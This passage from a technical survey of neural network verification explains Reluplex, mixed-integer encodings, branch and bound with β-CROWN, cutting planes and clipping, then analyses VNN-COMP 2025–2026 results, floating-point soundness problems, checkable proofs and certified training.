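2. Now a₁ no longer matches its input z₁ = x₁ + x₂, which is still 0. Reluplex raises z₁ to 2.5 by moving x₁ to its limit of 1.3 and x₂ to 1.2.
3. This makes z₂ = x₁ − x₂ equal to 0.1, while a₂ is still 0. Reluplex raises a₂ to 0.1.

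The margin is now −0.1 and every condition holds, so (1.3, 1.2) is a counterexample. Reluplex found it without splitting any ReLU into cases.

At radius 1 no counterexample exists, and the repairs can continue indefinitely. Reluplex therefore splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases once it has repaired that ReLU five times. After each change it tightens the ranges of the variables, which can determine whether other ReLUs are active or inactive. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of the rest.

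They tested the method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, and 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each could replace it using less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

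Reluplex proved two properties for 42 of the networks that rule out the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and timed out on the other four. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a fault already seen in simulations.

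Reluplex checked one network's local robustness in L∞ balls around five inputs. At one input, it took 6 seconds to prove robustness for radius 0.01 and about four hours for radius 0.1. At another, it found a counterexample for radius 0.05 and proved robustness for 0.025, so the largest safe radius lies between the two.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight queries that each had a solution, with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, the mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three, and four other solvers each solved at most two. Reluplex was fast partly because it used ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

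Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, proved 134 ACAS Xu queries in a total of about 22 minutes, according to 2024 competition results collected in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025).

### Mixed-integer programming

A verifier can also hand the search for patterns to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU a switch b that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. For a unit with input z between l and u and output a, the constraints are

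a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·b, a ≤ z − l(1 − b), b ∈ {0, 1}.

If b = 0, the third constraint forces a to be 0. If b = 1, the fourth requires a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z. In each case, the other upper limit is too loose to matter. Textbooks call these "big-M" constraints, after the large constant M that switches a constraint off. If b can take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle relaxation, which the solver uses to bound the patterns it has not yet separated.

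The constants should be as small as possible. Several earlier verifiers used a single M, the larger of −l and u, in place of both limits. For an input range of −0.5 to 2, the separate limits give the upper line 0.8z + 0.4, while M = 2 gives z/2 + 1. At z = 0, the looser line allows an output of 1 instead of 0.4. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate limits with a single M on an MNIST network, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

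They computed l and u by interval propagation first, then solved linear programs only for the units whose state the intervals did not determine. This halved the total time. They also computed the ranges over the ball around each image, whereas earlier verifiers computed them over all valid images. Without this restriction, the mean time rose to 58 seconds.

The resulting verifier found the nearest adversarial examples for MNIST images 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It also handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at radius 8/255. It reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images, partly because the network misclassified 73% of the images unaltered, and those need no search. An exact method with a time limit does not always do better than an incomplete one. On the network with 500 ReLUs, an incomplete verifier based on semidefinite relaxation certified 372 images on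 which the exact verifier ran out of time.

### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound internally, but they are slow on large networks. Many newer verifiers implement branch and bound themselves. They bound each case with linear bound propagation, which suits graphics processors. They first compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, they run the network on the input where the bound is lowest to check whether it is a counterexample. If it isn't, they split the problem in two and repeat on each part.

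For the example network at radius 1, the first bound is −0.5, and its lowest point is at x₁ = 1, where the true margin is 0.5. The verifier therefore splits the first ReLU:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, its output is 0, and the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(z₂). Since z₂ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5, which proves this case.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, its output is z₁. With the upper line z₂/2 + 1 for the other ReLU, the margin is at least 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. This equals −0.5 at (1, 1), so the verifier has to split the second ReLU as well.
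  - If z₂ ≤ 0, the margin is 2.5 − z₁, which is at least 0.5.
  - If z₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5.

Three cases are enough for the four patterns here because a single bound covered both patterns with z₁ ≤ 0. On larger networks, an early proof can remove an enormous number of patterns.

A verifier can also split the range of an input, which works best for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks. In the example, halving the range of x₁ gives bounds of about 1.17 for the left half and −0.17 for the right, so only the right half needs more work. Halving the range of x₂ gives −0.17 for both halves.

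A poor choice of split can double the remaining work, so verifiers try to predict the best one. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two common rules for choosing which ReLU to split. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound and chooses the split with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds for each, and chooses the one with the largest improvement.

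The order in which the verifier visits the open cases also affects how quickly it finds a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) introduced Oliva, which first visits the cases most likely to contain one. It favours cases with very negative bounds and those that already include many splits, since splitting leaves fewer approximations. A variant sometimes picks less promising cases at random, especially early in the search, in case the ranking is misleading. Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest for false claims, because one counterexample ends the search, while a true claim requires the verifier to prove every case in any order.

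### How a multiplier carries a split into the bound

Each split adds a condition such as z ≥ 0. A linear program can include this condition directly, but ordinary bound propagation minimises over the whole ball, and the minimum may occur at an input that violates the condition. This problem arises for upper bounds but not for the lower bounds above, because their worst inputs satisfy the conditions.

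When z₁ ≥ 0, the margin is at most 2.5 − z₁, because the other ReLU cannot be negative. The maximum of this expression within the case is 2.5, at z₁ = 0. Over the whole square it reaches 4.5 at (−1, −1), but that point is outside the case because z₁ = −2 there.

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a multiple of the split condition to the bound. For any β ≥ 0, the term βz₁ is never negative in this case, so adding it to an upper bound gives another valid upper bound:

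m ≤ 2.5 − z₁ + βz₁ = 2.5 − (1 − β)z₁ ≤ 2.5 + 2|1 − β|.

The last step uses only the bounds −2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2, which hold throughout the square. With β = 0, which ignores the split, the bound is 4.5. With β = 0.5 it is 3.5, and with β = 1 it is exactly 2.5. For a lower bound, the verifier subtracts βz₁ instead, and for an inactive unit it reverses the signs.

When the backward pass reaches the split unit, the multiplier β changes the coefficient of z, which takes almost no extra computation. Each split unit has its own multiplier, and the verifier improves all the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. The best multipliers give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split conditions.

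Multipliers also reveal cases that contain no inputs. Suppose x₁ runs from 0.5 to 1 and the case requires both z₁ and z₂ to be at most 0. Either condition can hold alone, but both cannot hold together because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at least 1. The lower bound 2.5 + β(z₁ + z₂) is therefore at least 2.5 + β, which grows without limit as β increases. This happens only when the case is empty, so the verifier can discard it. Without such a check, bound propagation may keep splitting empty cases and fail to be complete.

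Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound ran up to 1,000 times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programs on a CIFAR-10 benchmark. β-CROWN became the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

### Cutting planes and learned clauses

Even α,β-CROWN sometimes ran out of time on queries that a general mixed-integer solver settled quickly, occasionally without any splitting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, attributed this to the solver's cutting planes, or cuts. These are extra inequalities that hold for every computation the network can perform but exclude some solutions of the relaxed problem.

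Their method, GCP-CROWN, accepts any linear inequality on the inputs and outputs of ReLUs and on their switches b, even if the units are in different layers. Each cut enters the bound through a multiplier, just as a split does. The joint inequality a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, which made the linear program exact for the example network, is one such cut. With a multiplier of 1, it gives

m ≥ 2.5 − a₁ − a₂ + (a₁ + a₂ − 2) = 0.5,

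without any splits. GCP-CROWN obtains its cuts from a mixed-integer solver that runs on ordinary processors with branching turned off, while the graphics processor carries out branch and bound. It was the first verifier to solve every query in a benchmark called oval20, at an average of less than 5 seconds each. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many queries as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

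Branch and bound can also produce cuts by itself. Suppose it has proved that there is no counterexample when units 3 and 20 are active and unit 8 is inactive. The inequality b₃ + b₂₀ − b₈ ≤ 1 excludes exactly this combination. This cut adds little to the search, because every other case in the tree already differs from the combination in at least one state. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, which therefore tries to remove units from the combination. If the multiplier for unit 8 is zero, the proof may not have depended on that unit's state. Removing unit 8 gives the cut b₃ + b₂₀ ≤ 1, which also restricts cases where unit 8 is active.

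NeuralSAT similarly learns from failed combinations, but records them as logical clauses. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built it on DPLL(T), the standard algorithm for solving logical formulas that contain arithmetic. One part of the program chooses states for the ReLUs, and another uses over-approximation to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If a counterexample is impossible, the program adds a clause that forbids the responsible combination. It can also restart the search with different choices and keep the clauses it has learned. Reluplex already used a related technique to undo several splits at once. For example, if a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, Reluplex can undo the last three together.

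Unlike a clause, which applies only to ReLUs whose states the verifier has chosen, a cut also constrains the binary variables for ReLU states when they take fractional values, so it can tighten the bound before the verifier splits those ReLUs.

### Shrinking the region that still needs proof

Most of these verifiers compute the ranges of the hidden units once, for the whole ball, and keep them throughout the search. Each split makes narrower ranges possible, but recomputing them all is slow, taking 10 seconds per case in an example from Zhou and colleagues. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, uses linear bounds the verifier has already computed to shrink the input region, then evaluates the stored bounds for the hidden units on the smaller region. In the same example, this takes 0.3 seconds.

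For the example network, the first bound on the margin was 0.5 − x₁. This is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 still need a proof. On this strip, z₁ and z₂ each run from −0.5 to 2, which gives both ReLUs the tighter upper line 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is

m ≥ 2.5 − 0.8(z₁ + z₂) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6x₁,

which is at least 0.1. Clipping the square once therefore proves robustness without splitting either ReLU.

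Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because it always reduces the region to a box, even when the remaining inputs form a smaller shape inside it. Their other variant, complete clipping, keeps the exact inequality and uses it to tighten the range of each selected hidden unit. With a single inequality, the verifier needs only one multiplier, which it can find exactly by sorting a list of values. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten steps.

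Complete clipping reduces the number of cases but can increase the total time. On the competition benchmark lsnc, it reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5 million and the total time from 115 to 84 seconds. On another, nn4sys, it halved the number of cases but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping removed slightly fewer cases on nn4sys and took 1,166 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the successive methods on image classifiers, using L∞ radii of 0.3 for the MNIST network and 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 network. The other two datasets contain small photographs from 100 and 200 classes. The table shows the percentage of queries that each method proved within its time limit, and an upper bound on the percentage that any verifier could prove.

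| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (CNN-A-Adv) | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (CNN-B-Adv) | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

On the MNIST network, the best methods leave only 0.5% of the queries undecided. On the CIFAR-10 network, all the improvements since β-CROWN add just 4.5 percentage points, and 13.5% remain undecided.

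## What current verifiers prove, and how far their answers hold

Developers who publish a verification method usually choose the networks, settings and time limits for comparing it with rival methods. The annual competition VNN-COMP removes much of that freedom, so its results are better evidence of what current tools can do. Those results include wrong answers, and some of the disputes about them arise because the network in a proof differs from the program that runs.

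### The results of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ran every tool themselves on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chose either a machine with a graphics processor or one with more processor cores, and fixed its tool's settings before the organisers published the final queries. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each query, and these limits can total at most six hours per benchmark. Answering before the time limit does not improve a tool's score.

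The organisers add up a tool's points on each benchmark and rescale them so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. In 2025, the regular track consisted of the 16 benchmarks for which at least half of the participants had voted, and the other nine formed an extended track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of July 2026, when there were 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. The leading tools scored as follows on the regular track:

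| Tool | Score in 2025 (maximum 1,600) | Queries solved | Score in 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |

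α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2025, solved 95% of the 2,699 queries in that year's regular benchmarks, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. But 1,080 of the solved queries came from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks classify sentences from 30 input numbers and have one hidden layer of 128 units. All 124 queries that α,β-CROWN did not solve concerned image classifiers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of 3,373 queries.

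A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a new verifier that came second in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines mostly known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it on the regular track.

Another newcomer, SuperSimple, shows which queries need such elaborate methods. It runs a gradient attack, then tries to prove the property by linear bound propagation with optimised slopes, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. A standard attack was therefore enough to refute most of the false properties, but most of the true ones needed more than a single round of bounding. The comparison somewhat understates what simple methods can do, because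 SuperSimple had results on only 17 benchmarks.

### What a parameter count hides

Researchers often measure a verifier's scalability by the number of parameters in the largest network it has handled. For α,β-CROWN in 2025, that network was the image classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The verifier solved all 18 queries on VGG-16, 17 of them with a proof. However, the queries range from allowing changes to one randomly chosen pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values.

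When only one input value can change, the perturbation ball is a line segment, and most ReLUs are likely to keep the same state along a short segment. A query with few unstable ReLUs can be easy even if the network has many weights. In VGG-16, for example, the last three layers hold about 124 million parameters but only 8,192 ReLUs. A perfect score on this benchmark therefore does not mean that α,β-CROWN could certify VGG-16 when every pixel may change by up to 8/255.

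Other benchmarks from 2025 show how little the parameter count predicts:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 perturbed | 18 | 100% |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
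| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |

The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. Their designer built them from separate paths, then stacked the paths into ordinary fully connected layers so that more tools could read them.

The vision transformers had the lowest share of solved queries in the table, although they are the smallest networks. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, whereas the standard "base" vision transformer has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, also replaced the standard layer normalisation with a simpler operation. The radius is 1/255 in the L∞ norm, one eighth of the usual choice for small colour photographs. Even so, with a limit of 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved only 125 of the 200 queries, PyRAT proved 83 and NeuralSAT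 proved 67.

One network can be harder to verify than another that computes the same function. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs without changing its outputs, and its developers use it to make harder versions of old benchmarks. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of a set that mixed original and rewritten networks, and the next best tool solved 35%.

### Which queries enter a benchmark

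The share of queries a tool solves also depends on how the benchmark's proposers chose the queries. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that basic CROWN could certify. About 18% of the remaining queries have known adversarial examples. For the vision transformers, the team removed images that a CROWN-like method could certify and images on which a strong attack succeeded.

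SuperSimple's 2026 results show the filter's effect. On CIFAR-100, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other tool, but no proofs. On the CORA benchmark, whose description mentions no such filter, it solved 147 of 180 queries, five fewer than the best tools.

A benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen proposed in 2026 shows how much selecting hard queries can lower a verifier's solve rate. He ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 queries about six image classifiers, and it solved 95% of them and timed out on the rest. For the competition, he selected ten queries per classifier, deliberately including a large share of slow ones. α,β-CROWN had timed out on 18 of these 60 queries, so it had originally solved 70% of them. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, it solved 63%. Most of the drop from 95% to 63% therefore comes from the selection.

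Leaving out queries that every tool can solve is reasonable when comparing tools, since those queries reveal no differences. But the share of the remaining queries solved is not the networks' certified accuracy, and it can't be used to infer what fraction of ordinary test images a verifier would certify.

Removing attackable images also makes false proofs harder to detect, because a wrong answer of "proved" is contradicted only when some tool finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team acknowledges that, for this reason, the vision transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. On an object-detection benchmark in 2025, NNV returned 71 proofs for 72 queries, ten more than α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample, so the additional proofs could not be checked from the competition results.

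### Counting wrong answers

Some tools in the competition do not guarantee sound proofs. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled inputs, and the samples can miss the extremes. Its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Every answer of "proved" still earns full points unless the organisers find it wrong.

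Running the network on a counterexample does not always settle disagreements between tools, because the result can depend on the machine. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property being checked on one machine but not on another. The machines rounded intermediate results differently, and the outputs were close enough to the limit for this to change the outcome. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation on their own machine and once allowing a tolerance of 0.000001.

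The choice made a large difference to the number of wrong answers on the regular track:

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With no tolerance, the scoring gave credit for contradictory answers to the same query. On safeNLP, which had 1,080 queries, SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 647 counterexamples, so both tools earned points for contradictory answers on at least 362 queries. On CIFAR-100, which had 200 queries, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so they conflicted on at least 19. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and its CIFAR-100 score fell from 100, the best of any tool, to 0.

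A tolerance can also make a true claim appear false. In the example network from the earlier sections, the largest safe radius is 1.25, so the network is robust at radius 1.2499995. If a counterexample's inputs may exceed their limits by 0.000001, a tool can submit the point (1.2500005, 0), which has a margin of −0.000001. This point changes the label, but it lies outside the ball that the claim covers.

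The 2026 rules separate the two problems. A counterexample's inputs must now satisfy their limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on those inputs using a fixed version of standard software on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and the organisers penalise any tool that returned "proved". If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that returned "proved" are not penalised because of it. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run itself uses rounded arithmetic, so the result in very close cases still depends on the chosen software and machine.

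The counts for 2026 also combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 wrong answers, far more than any other tool. A last-minute bug had made it output invalid counterexamples. A user can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it once, but can't detect a false proof that way.

### The function in the proof and the program that runs

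Most verification algorithms treat a network as a function of real numbers, with every sum and product exact. A computer stores most numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and rounds after each operation. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary with the hardware and the software library.

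Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. First, the verifier uses floating-point arithmetic, so a lower bound it computes as slightly positive may really be slightly negative. Second, the deployed program also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function from the exact one, and a verifier that is sound over the real numbers may not be sound for that program.

In the example network, rounding error is harmless at radius 1, where the minimum margin is 0.5. At radius 1.2499999, the minimum margin is 0.0000002, slightly less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 2.5. A proof for the exact function is still correct there, but it does not determine the sign of the margin that a 32-bit program computes. A verifier would have to account for each rounding step to establish that sign.

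In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that floating-point rounding can make verifiers give wrong answers in practice. For networks trained by others, they found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier returned wrong results. They concluded that a reliable verifier must model the rounding in both its own calculations and the network's, or allow for it conservatively.

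Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that someone could design a network that a complete verifier declares robust even though it is not robust when run. They also found that very small changes to the network's weights defeated this construction, but they expected other numerical attacks to remain possible.

For a network trained in the ordinary way, rounding error is mainly a risk to certificates with a margin close to zero. If someone designed the network to pass verification falsely, the error can be large, and a "proved" answer from a verifier that ignores rounding is weak evidence.

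In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász and colleagues examined verifiers that account for their own rounding errors. They proved that output bounds that are correct in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed program, which may use a different precision or order of operations. They designed networks whose behaviour depended on these details. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks, including methods that are sound over the real numbers.

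### Allowing for rounding

Verifiers usually guard against their own rounding errors by rounding outward. When a result falls between two numbers the computer can store, the verifier uses the lower one for a lower bound and the higher one for an upper bound. Each interval then contains the exact value. It also contains the value the deployed program computes, if that program performs the same operations in the same order and at the same precision. The results of Szász and colleagues concern programs that do not meet this condition.

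PyRAT's developers state that their tool accounts for floating-point rounding. They ran it on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025 and on one with a graphics processor in 2026, when their description limited the claim to calculations on ordinary processors. PyRAT's two wrong answers in 2025 were both on MetaRoom, a benchmark of small camera movements, and counted as wrong only when the tolerance was applied. They don't necessarily refute the claim, because a counterexample that needs a tolerance may not violate the original property.

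A verifier can also bound the program's total rounding error and require the proven margin to exceed it. Textbook error analysis shows that, in 32-bit arithmetic, the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 0.00000006 times the sum of the products' absolute values, regardless of the order of addition. The verifier can widen every unit's range by this bound and carry the wider ranges through the remaining layers. For the example network at radius 1, the total error is below 0.000002, far less than the margin of 0.5.

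This approach would also handle networks designed to exploit rounding. Rounding error can change the label only if it is at least as large as the margin. Any valid bound on the error would then be at least that large too, so the verifier would return "unknown" instead of a false proof. However, the error bound grows with the width and depth of the network, so some correct certificates would also become "unknown". The bound must also match the precision the hardware uses, which may be lower than 32 bits.

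### Benchmarks with known answers

Even a verifier that handles rounding correctly can contain ordinary programming errors. Testing it on queries with known answers can reveal them. In SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, and translated each into a network much as in the NP-completeness argument described earlier. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 queries correctly. SobolBox answered ten correctly and 33 incorrectly.

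SoundnessBench is a benchmark for detecting false proofs. Its networks contain counterexamples, planted during training, that standard attacks seldom find. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), the original study, reported that the benchmark had revealed bugs in well-known verifiers.

All 50 queries in the 2025 competition version had a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found every one. NeuralSAT found 30 but returned "proved" for 12 others, and CORA returned "proved" for 18. The scoring without a tolerance awarded points for these 30 false proofs, so the competition's lower count of wrong answers was too low, regardless of one's view of the tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues proposed using known answers as the ground truth in future scoring.

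ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, uses a check that needs no planted answers. It runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the values inside the network with the bounds the verifier computed for them. A value outside its bounds reveals an error in the verifier, even if the final answer is right. As with failed attacks, finding no error does not prove that there is none. ACT had ten wrong answers in the 2026 competition.

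### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output its proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check. For verifiers based on linear programs, the proof can consist of multipliers. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that the inequalities can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added to give an obvious contradiction. Finding these multipliers can be difficult, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

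For the example network at radius 1, the proof must show that no input has a margin of 0 or less. Such an input would need hidden values a₁ and a₂ with a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5. Branch and bound splits the problem into the same three cases as before. If both ReLUs are active, for example, a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂. Adding these equations gives a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, and multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 shows that the sum is at most 2. Since the sum must also be at least 2.5, this gives the contradiction 2.5 ≤ 2. The other two cases end in the same contradiction.

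The checker confirms that the arithmetic in each case is correct and that the three cases cover all four patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. It can avoid rounding in its own calculations by using exact fractions.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac and colleagues, 2022) extended the verifier Marabou to produce proofs that a separate program can check. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases, with little additional running time. The original checker was written in C++ and could itself contain errors. Desmartin and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that the checker accepts only correct proofs.

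The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 ReLUs each, so overhead that is low on them may not be low on large image classifiers. A branch-and-bound proof must cover every case the verifier examined, and there can be millions. Methods that avoid splitting, such as clipping, can therefore shorten both the proof and the search.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) introduced a proof format that different verifiers can share. A proof records the tree of cases and the ReLU states that define each one, and the checker must confirm that no case contains a counterexample. This adds little work for the verifier but more for the checker. The paper's checker performed much better than earlier ones on 400 problems involving 16 networks.

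Many fast verifiers first replace the network with a simpler approximation, which adds a step that also needs checking. Elboher and colleagues (2025) divide the proof into two parts, one showing that the simplified network satisfies the property and the other showing that this result carries over to the original network.

A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it usually still applies only to the exact mathematical function. Extending it to the deployed program requires a separate bound on that program's rounding error. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now a tool can earn full points for "proved" without supplying anything others can check.

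## Networks trained or built to be certified

The length of proof needed depends on both the network and the verifier. Developers can train a network on a verifier's bounds or build it from layers that limit how much the distance between two inputs can grow. Both approaches yield far more certificates than ordinary training, but they lower clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

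### What ordinary training leaves out

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy. For one image, this is

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(score of rival class − score of correct class)),

where the sum runs over the rival classes. The loss falls as the margin grows, but it depends only on the training image itself, so the margin can be large there and collapse nearby. Around one CIFAR-10 image, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, found that a standard network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07.

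Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, used ordinary training to bring ten small MNIST networks to 99.4% accuracy each. With five minutes per query, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 22% of the images on average at an L∞ radius of 0.008, which is about two of the 255 steps between black and white.

Adversarial training replaces the training images with altered versions that an attack has found. This makes a network more robust but does little to make the robustness provable. Tjeng and colleagues found that a network trained this way had several times as many unstable ReLUs as one of the same design trained with Wong and Kolter's bound.

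### Training on a bound of the worst-case loss

Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss in the ball. Finding that loss exactly is as hard as exact verification, so training methods use estimates. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss because it may miss the worst input. A verifier gives lower bounds on the margins, and substituting these into the loss formula gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

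With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. For the example network at radius 1, with A as the correct class, the values are:

| Margin used | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True minimum, on the right-hand edge | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Interval bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Interval-bound training, usually called IBP after interval bound propagation, minimises the loss in the last row. Standard software can compute the gradient of this loss, so training can adjust the weights to tighten the bound.

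Suppose training changed the example network's margin to 2.5 − 2ReLU(x₁). The true minimum over the square would still be 0.5, but interval propagation would now find it exactly, and the loss would fall from 1.70 to 0.47. However, the original network labels the point (0, 3), outside the square, as B, with a margin of −0.5, while the new one labels it A. If the correct label there is B, the network has become easier to certify but less accurate.

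### Why looser bounds often train better

Networks trained with interval bounds often have higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter linear bounds. This is surprising because a tighter bound penalises the network less for errors that come only from the relaxation, so it should interfere less with training. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and Balunović, 2021) attributes the result to two other properties of a relaxation, continuity and sensitivity.

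CROWN's rule for the lower line makes its bounds discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the weights can make them jump. For a unit whose input ranges from −1 to 0.99, the rule gives the line 0, so the lower bound on the unit's output is 0. If the upper end of the range rises to 1.01, the rule gives the line z, and the lower bound drops to −1. Interval propagation gives 0 in both cases. Training relies on gradients, which describe the effect of small changes but not these jumps.

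Sensitivity describes how irregularly the bound varies as the weights change. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) treats it as an indicator of how many local minima the loss has. Jovanović and Balunović modified tight relaxations to improve one property, but this often worsened another.

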